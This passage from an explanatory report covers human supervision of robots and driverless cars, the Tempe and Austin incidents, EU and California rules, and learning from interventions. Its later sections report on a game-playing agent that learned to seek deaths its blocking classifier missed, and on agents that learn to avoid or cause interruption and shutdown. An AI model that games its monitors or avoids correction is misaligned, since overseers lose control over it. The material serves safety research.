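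The patrol also said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident. Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously, so one could have helped only if the car had sent a request or someone had called the company. The officers at the scene could see the danger, but they had no quick way to control the car except by putting their own vehicles in front of it.

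## Where human supervision fails and what the rules require

A person with enough time to intervene may still fail to prevent harm. Long periods of reliable automation can leave people unpractised and inattentive, and even an attentive person can give the wrong answer.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument against leaving emergencies to people. It discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers may see people as unreliable and automate whatever they can. That leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate.

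Operators must then do these tasks with fading skills. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects back and forth. Someone who has only watched the process for a long time may become inexperienced again. During a fault, they cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the machine or from their own clumsy correction. They also know less about the current situation. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. A person who has to take over immediately has no time for this and must act on very little information.

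Suppose 40 assistants look after a fleet of hospital robots that has ten serious emergencies a year. Each assistant handles one about every four years. If better robots halve the number of emergencies, the gap grows to eight years. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) found that the same problems persisted in three fields that depend on technology.

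Bainbridge suggests that operators practise by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or by training on a simulator. Practice seems to make people faster. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' review took over sooner the second time, although by then they had some idea of what was coming. Simulators cannot cover faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses.

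*The ironies of human factors* (2025) adds that safety specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although their own training and procedures would rarely work without it. A drill for the delivery robot might teach assistants to send a stopped robot to the nearest wall, but an assistant who sees a nurse squeezing past on that side should do something else. Marking this as an error would discourage the judgement that makes a person useful.

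### Watching for something that rarely happens

Attention fades much faster than skill. Drawing on vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person can effectively monitor a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the basic monitoring, but it is then unclear who will notice if the alarm fails. Making people keep a log helps little, because they can write down numbers without taking them in.

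Over-reliance is a separate problem that can affect even fully alert people. Once a system has been right many times, people check it less. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that this happens when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not prevent it. They also discuss automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine has not reported it.

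Drivers who supervise partly automated cars have similar difficulties. In a 2020 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, volunteers drove such cars for a month. Those whose cars both steered and kept their distance from the vehicle ahead were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning.

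Attention reminders are a common remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. In a small study that the same institute published in 2024, drivers learned to respond before the reminders escalated but still did other things between reminders. They could respond in time without watching the road continuously.

More reliable automation can be safer overall even if people supervise it less well. Suppose a robot fails 100 times a year and its supervisor misses 10% of the failures, so ten go unhandled. An improved robot fails only ten times a year, but its supervisor has grown complacent and misses half, so five go unhandled. The number of unhandled failures has only halved, although the robot is ten times as reliable. A safety calculation based on the supervisor's earlier 10% miss rate would give only one unhandled failure a year.

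### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo under the control of Uber's experimental driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The times come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

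| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
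| 1.2 | Finds a bicycle directly in the car's path and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The software detected the woman early but never predicted her path correctly. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object, either standing still or travelling along the next lane. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

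Uber deliberately included the one-second delay to avoid violent braking for false alarms. When avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the software's limit still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

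Full braking when the delay began might have made a large difference. The car was then about 22 m from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. At 0.92 g, the deceleration that police found possible on that road, it could have stopped in about 21 m. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have slowed to about 14 mph by the time it reached her.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

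The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The lower figure counts from when the car came out of a curve, 74 m from the point of impact. The car was moving at about 20 m/s and needed about 22 m to stop, which left 52 m, or 2.6 seconds, in which to start braking. The average takeover time in Zhang's review was 2.72 seconds, but an operator already watching with a foot over the brake would probably have been faster. An attentive operator therefore had a good chance of preventing the death, but little time to spare.

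The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. An inward-facing camera recorded every operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. In the previous year, the company had caught 18 operators using their phones, and it had retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

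After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. These measures address known causes of inattention, but the NTSB said only that they begin to correct the problem and gave no figures for their effect.

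The evidence for the technical changes is stronger, though it comes from simulation. Uber removed the braking delay, kept the Volvo's emergency braking switched on and changed its software to keep an object's movement history after reclassifying it. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

Bainbridge had recommended the same approach 35 years earlier. She wrote that failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the system.

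### The wrong answer in Austin

A remote assistant can also turn a safe situation into a dangerous one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires, and was the first vehicle to do so.

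Three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had passed, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

The car was standing still and could have waited, so speed was not the problem here. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars can reject advice, but this car accepted it.

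The assistant's mistake was part of a wider problem. The month before, Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Another followed on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. More attentive assistants would not correct errors that a car makes without consulting them.

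One remedy is to let a single person stop a car but require two independent checks before it moves again. Suppose cars stop for 10,000 school buses whose signals are on, and assistants wrongly clear the car to pass in 1 case in 200. If the car needs only the assistant's approval, 50 cars pass illegally. If the car must also confirm that the signals are off, and its own check is wrong in 1 of 50 of those cases, only one car passes illegally.

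The benefit would be smaller if the same glare misled both the assistant and the car. Cars would also wait longer beside buses whose signals really were off. That delay is reasonable on a street where waiting is safe, but in the flooded corridor the same rule could leave the robot standing in front of the beds while two checks gave conflicting results.

Remote staff are more useful once an automatic response has dealt with the immediate danger. According to the NTSB, a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica had begun to brake before the impact and stopped almost immediately afterwards. A remote assistant then called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

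### Who takes the blame

After an accident, attention often turns to the last person who could have acted. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the technology.

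The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She was partly to blame, because she had a clear view of the road and chose to watch a television show. But Uber had designed the software to rely on her when it would not brake hard enough, and it had removed the colleague who might have told her to put the phone away.

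A fair judgement depends on what a competent person could have done with the information, time and authority available. By this standard, nobody could blame the delivery robot's assistant for failing to prevent a slide that began 1.5 seconds after the first sign of trouble. The assistant would be more responsible for leaving the robot in front of the beds for several minutes, if the hospital had provided a usable picture and permission to move it.

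Companies can make responsibility clearer by deciding in advance who may stop the robot, who may restart it and who takes over if that person does not answer. The law can also hold the company responsible directly. Under California's new rules, police can cite a driverless-car company for a moving violation, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*.

### What the law demands of a supervisor

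A law may require a person to be available without ensuring that they know enough or can act soon enough. The main rules in Europe and California differ on these points:

| Rule | Must a person be present? | Must they be informed? | Must they be able to act? | Must they be fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machines | A remote supervisor, but not one who watches continuously | Yes, through alerts and a full view of the machine | Yes, to stop it or move it to safety | No time limit |
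| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Someone must be able to oversee the system while it is in use | Yes, including about its limits | Yes, to override or stop it | No time limit |
| California, test drivers | Yes | Must monitor the road, the vehicle and the software | Yes, by taking over the driving | "Immediately" |
| California, contact with first responders | Company staff must be reachable | By the first responder's call or message | Must respond and redirect cars | 30 seconds for calls, two minutes for directions to leave an area |

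The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) governs machinery and applies from 20 January 2027. It should cover the hospital's delivery robot, but it excludes motor vehicles such as driverless taxis. For machines that have "self-evolving behaviour" and work with some autonomy, the safety requirements in Annex III state that "it shall be possible at all times to correct the machinery". This wording does not specify who must make the correction or how quickly.

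Autonomous mobile machines must also have a supervisory function where relevant. The annex defines this as "remote non-permanent surveillance", so one person may supervise several robots and look only when needed. The supervisor must get a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, as well as alerts about existing or developing danger. The supervisor may stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, but only while able to see its working area directly or through a camera.

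This condition prevents a supervisor from driving a robot blind. In the flooded corridor, where reflections spoil the camera image, it might also prevent the assistant from moving the robot out of the beds' way. A handle that lets staff release the brakes and push the robot would then be even more useful.

An outside body must assess certain learned safety components before they go on sale. According to a summary by the European Parliament, these are components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A learned runtime monitor that triggers an emergency stop could be one of them. However, the regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before release, as most robots' networks do.

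Updates raise a similar uncertainty. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if it is "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer" and creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. So if the manufacturer planned an update, the retrained policy could behave quite differently without meeting this definition.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more explicit about the weaknesses of supervisors. It requires that people can oversee high-risk systems "effectively" while they are in use. The provider must enable supervisors to understand what the system can and cannot do, to remain aware of the risk of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, and to interrupt it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". This standard is better than only requiring the system to stop, because a robot that has halted in front of patients' beds is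 not in a safe state.

But research on automation bias shows that being aware of over-reliance does not prevent it. Article 14 sets no maximum response time and does not require regular drills. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". This requirement would help an assistant who hesitates because they are unsure whether they may move the robot.

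These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in recruitment. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus is also meant to spare machinery makers from two overlapping sets of rules by dealing with AI in machinery through the machinery rules. A robot maker's detailed duties may therefore depend more on the Machinery Regulation than on Article 14.

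California has set time limits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Under the rules, as explained in the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, a test driver must monitor the road, the vehicle and the driving software, and is expected to take over "immediately" if safety requires it. The Tempe operator would not have met this requirement, but the requirement does not prevent lapses of attention.

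The rules set "licensing qualifications and permitting and training requirements" for remote staff (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Training might have helped the assistant in Austin recognise the bus's signals, but it cannot rule out a wrong answer, so the car still needs its own check.

The DMV also stopped requiring companies to report every time a test vehicle left autonomous mode, because it found that these reports gave little useful information about safety. Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because the driving system has failed. This makes the reports more relevant, but they no longer include precautionary takeovers, even those that prevented an accident.

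California's emergency provisions for autonomous vehicles took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. If emergency officials declare an area off limits, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to The Robot Report. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case, so the 30-second limit is a large improvement if companies can meet it when many people call at once.

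Thirty seconds is soon enough to start moving a stopped car out of an ambulance's way, but a car driving at 30 mph travels about 400 m in that time. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave. Both limits depend on someone contacting the company, but the highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo when its officers had to block a car on Interstate 280.

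## Learning from human interventions

Every intervention leaves a recording that engineers can use to retrain the robot. Suppose an assistant takes over the delivery robot as it rolls towards the patients' beds, steers it to the wall and hands back control. Each part of the event teaches something different:

1. The run before the takeover shows what kind of trouble the policy gets into by itself.
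2. The moment of takeover shows that a person thought the robot was going wrong. It comes later than the mistake itself, because people take time to react.
3. The correction shows how to get out of a bad position. Ordinary demonstrations seldom include this, because skilled operators rarely get into such positions, which is one reason why a policy's small errors compound.
4. The return of control marks a position from which the assistant trusted the policy to continue.
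5. In retraining, engineers add the recording to the older data, and the next release of the policy learns from both.

### Corrections on real robots

In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) tested whether short corrections teach a robot arm more than extra demonstrations do. An operator watched the arm, pressed a trigger to take over, and released it to return control to the policy. A rolling memory held the latest camera images and arm positions, so the recording included the moments before the takeover. The researchers kept only this short recording from the run.

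They trained a first policy on 20 full demonstrations, collected 20 corrections while it ran, retrained it and collected 20 more. For comparison, they trained another policy on 60 full demonstrations. Each result comes from ten trials:

| Task | 20 demonstrations | 60 demonstrations | 20 demonstrations and 40 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice scooped in 45 s | 4.0 g | 41.0 g | 49.2 g |
| Pen placed in a box, camera on the arm | 30% | 60% | 90% |
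| Pen placed in a box, fixed camera | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Trousers folded, camera on the arm | 30% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Trousers folded, fixed camera | 30% | 70% | 80% |

Ten trials are too few to draw a firm conclusion from any single row, but the corrections helped more in all five. They also took less time. The 60 rice demonstrations lasted 869 seconds in total, and the mixed set lasted 466. If the first 20 demonstrations took a third of the 869 seconds, the 40 corrections took about three minutes.

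*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines human corrections with trial and error. The robot learns while it practises, and a person takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for a position it cannot recover from. The program stores the robot's own actions in a collection of practice data, and stores the person's actions both there and in a separate collection of human data. Each training step draws equally from the two collections, so the few human actions have a large influence.

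The tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer, using two arms to fit a car dashboard, and threading a timing belt over pulleys. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6 hours. These hours include the robot's practice and pauses, and Luo and colleagues do not give a total for the interventions alone. Afterwards the robots succeeded in all 100 test trials of each individual task. Policies that only imitated people averaged 49.7%, although in most tasks they were trained on a similar number of demonstrations and corrections.

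The corrections mattered most on the hardest tasks. Without them, the same learning method had a success rate of 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard, even with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. By the rule of three, 100 successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

In one task, the robot used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower. Luo and colleagues gave it 30 demonstrations and no corrections, because correcting it in real time was impractical. A robot would likewise have no human correction to learn from in an emergency lasting a fraction of a second.

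Amin and colleagues used human corrections to improve their VLA, π\*0.6. They marked each action in the training data as having a positive or negative advantage, then ran the trained policy with the positive mark. This lets the policy learn from bad actions without repeating them. Corrections always got the positive mark, whatever the value function estimated. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies the same rule to humanoids in shops. The rule depends on the person's correction being good. In Austin, a remote assistant wrongly told a car to pass a school bus. If engineers stored such an answer as a correction, the next release would learn the mistake.

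For the espresso task, the company collected 414 runs without corrections and 429 with them. For box assembly, it collected 600 runs without corrections and 360 with them in each of two rounds. It counts runs, not hours of intervention. The final policy succeeded in more than 90% of espresso runs and failed about half as often as the version trained before this practice. The rate of box assembly fell after the first round, then rose to twice its original level after the second.

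These gains came from both corrections and independent practice, so it is unclear how much the corrections contributed. Amin and colleagues gave no corrections when the robot practiced folding T-shirts and shorts, partly because it had become nearly as fast as the experts and was hard to correct, but it still improved. In another test, it learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, succeeding in 97% of trials. Amin and colleagues attribute this to trial and error alone, but their appendix lists 658 correction runs for the same test. They consider corrections useful mainly for large mistakes, because taking over disrupts the run and even experts correct inconsistently.

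### Learning when a person would step in

All these methods require someone to watch the robot as it learns. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt to let that person stop watching, using programs that learned to play three Atari games. It treated these events as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner.

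A person watched a slowed-down game for 4.5 hours and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect. Each time, the program substituted a safe action and penalized the player. The researchers then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the blocking for the rest of the training.

No catastrophes occurred in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths still occurred, but the classifier lowered the rate from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. An earlier version had failed badly after 16 million frames. Dying at the right moment let the player repeat part of the first level and score more points, which gave it an incentive to find deaths that the classifier would not block. It learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner, a position unlike those in the classifier's training images. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels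 and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

A robot can also learn when to call a person. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, trained a network to estimate whether a person would intervene if the robot took a certain action. The network is trained to output −1 for the person's action and +1 for a robot action that differs from it by more than a set amount. A second training rule passes high values back to earlier moments, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. For example, if each step back multiplies the value by 0.9, a value of 1 at the mistake becomes 0.81 two steps earlier. The robot asks for help when the value exceeds a threshold, initially set so that about 5% of the robot's recorded actions exceed it. As the robot's actions become more like the person's, it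 asks less often.

Cai and colleagues tested this only in simulation, with a trained neural network in place of the person. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, with 2,000 steps of expert involvement, the learner succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 84% for the expert. An earlier method that asks for help when the robot is uncertain reached 58%. In MiniGrid, where the learner finds its way through simple rooms, the success rates were 63% for the learner, 78% for the expert and 42% for the earlier method. The learner therefore learned efficiently, but from an expert that was always available and never got tired. A real assistant may answer late or wrongly, which Cai and colleagues did not test.

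*UniIntervene++* (2026) goes further, using a learned program to decide when to intervene, choose the correction and return control. A person can still take over as a last resort. But such a program, like the Road Runner classifier, can learn only from past cases.

### When a rescue teaches the wrong lesson

A robot can learn from a successful rescue that the danger was harmless. Suppose its reward is −1 for each step until it completes a delivery and −1,000 for a collision. Each time it drives towards the beds, it would hit one if nobody intervened. An assistant steers it away in nine runs out of ten, and it completes the delivery 50 steps later. If engineers record the rescued runs as ordinary successes, the average value of driving towards the beds is

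0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −145.

The robot learns to prefer driving towards the beds, which it values at −145, over a safe detour of 200 steps, which has a value of −200. The −145 is correct for the robot and its assistant together, but the robot would score −1,000 on its own. Amin and colleagues' value function could make this error because it estimates the average result of all the behaviour in its data, including human help. Runs that fail without help counteract the error, but engineers cannot collect such runs where a failure would injure someone.

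Luo and colleagues similarly warn that if the operator repeatedly makes long interventions that end in success, especially early in training, the robot overestimates the value of its situation and learning can become unstable. They recommend making specific corrections and otherwise letting the robot explore by itself.

Engineers can also end the recording at the takeover and count it as a failure, or use a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the rescue. *UniIntervene++* describes a method called RLIF, which gives the robot a negative reward at the start of each intervention. The robot can then learn from the timing of an intervention even if the correction is clumsy. But a nervous assistant who takes over too often would teach the robot to avoid harmless situations.

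### Learning to avoid or seek interruption

A penalty for interventions also gives the robot a reason to avoid the person who intervenes. Even without a penalty, stopping a robot can change its total reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that if a shutdown brings a total reward of 0, an agent that expects a positive reward can do better by preventing the shutdown, and one that expects a negative reward can do better by causing it. The delivery robot that loses a point at every step would have a reason to cause a shutdown if being stopped ended its run without further penalty. With 50 steps to go, it would avoid losing 50 points.

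In 2016 Orseau and Armstrong studied which learning algorithms are safely interruptible, meaning that an agent interrupted during training still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Two other common kinds of algorithm, Sarsa and policy gradient methods, do not, although a simple modification can sometimes give them this property.

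Suppose the delivery robot can take either of two routes at a junction. The long route always earns 6 points. The short route leads to a doorway, where driving on earns 10 points and turning back earns 0. On half of its trips, a nurse at the doorway makes the robot turn back.

Q-learning values the short route by the best action available at the doorway:

max(10, 0) = 10.

The robot therefore continues to choose the short route and lets the nurse turn it back when she wants to. Sarsa uses the action that the robot actually takes at the doorway, including those that the nurse forces on it:

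0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

Since 5 is less than 6, the robot learns to take the long route and avoid the nurse. Training with a policy gradient method would have the same result, because it makes actions more likely when more reward follows them.

Q-learning can ignore the interruptions only if the robot is sometimes allowed to drive on. If the nurse turned it back every time, it could never learn that driving on earns 10 points. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the result requires certain conditions on exploration, and that interruptions must not be constant during learning.

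The log must also show that the robot turned back. If the nurse cuts the power and the robot is logged as driving on and receiving zero reward, Q-learning also computes an average of 5. A penalty like RLIF's has a similar effect because it changes the reward as well as the action.

A robot that treats every intervention as a sign of error has a reason to avoid interventions, but one that is indifferent to them learns less from their timing. Engineers could ask the person who intervenes to record why. The robot could then treat a takeover to prevent a collision as a sign of error, but not a stop to let hospital beds pass.

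### Do interventions make themselves unnecessary?

People intervene less often as a robot repeats the same task. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the share of time the robots spent under human control eventually fell to zero. But each robot practised one task at a fixed workplace, and the researchers did not test how well the policies generalised to unstructured surroundings.

A robot may continue to need protection from familiar dangers. Saunders and colleagues also trained a player that received penalties for catastrophic actions in Pong but whose actions nobody blocked after the first phase. It never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after a player had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The researchers concluded that it kept forgetting the danger as it continued to learn. Engineers who retrain a robot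 repeatedly should therefore keep past interventions in the training data and test each release on them.

As a robot improves, collecting examples of its remaining mistakes takes longer. Saunders and colleagues estimate the hours of supervision by multiplying the time per observation, the number of observations per catastrophic action and the number of catastrophic actions needed to train the classifier. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the player had learned to avoid the catastrophe, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take about 110 days.

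Fewer interventions are also weak evidence that robots can handle new kinds of danger. Suppose assistants take over a hospital's robots 100 times a month, 90 times for familiar causes and 10 times for new ones. If retraining eliminates all the familiar causes, takeovers fall by 90%, but the robots are no better prepared for the other 10 cases. The assistants then get a tenth of the practice, and every case they handle is new. Takeovers could also fall because the assistants have stopped paying attention, so the hospital should check whether collisions and near misses are falling too.

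The recordings can also help keep the assistants in practice. A hospital could replay past takeovers in a simulator, pause each one just before the person stepped in, and let an assistant take over from there.
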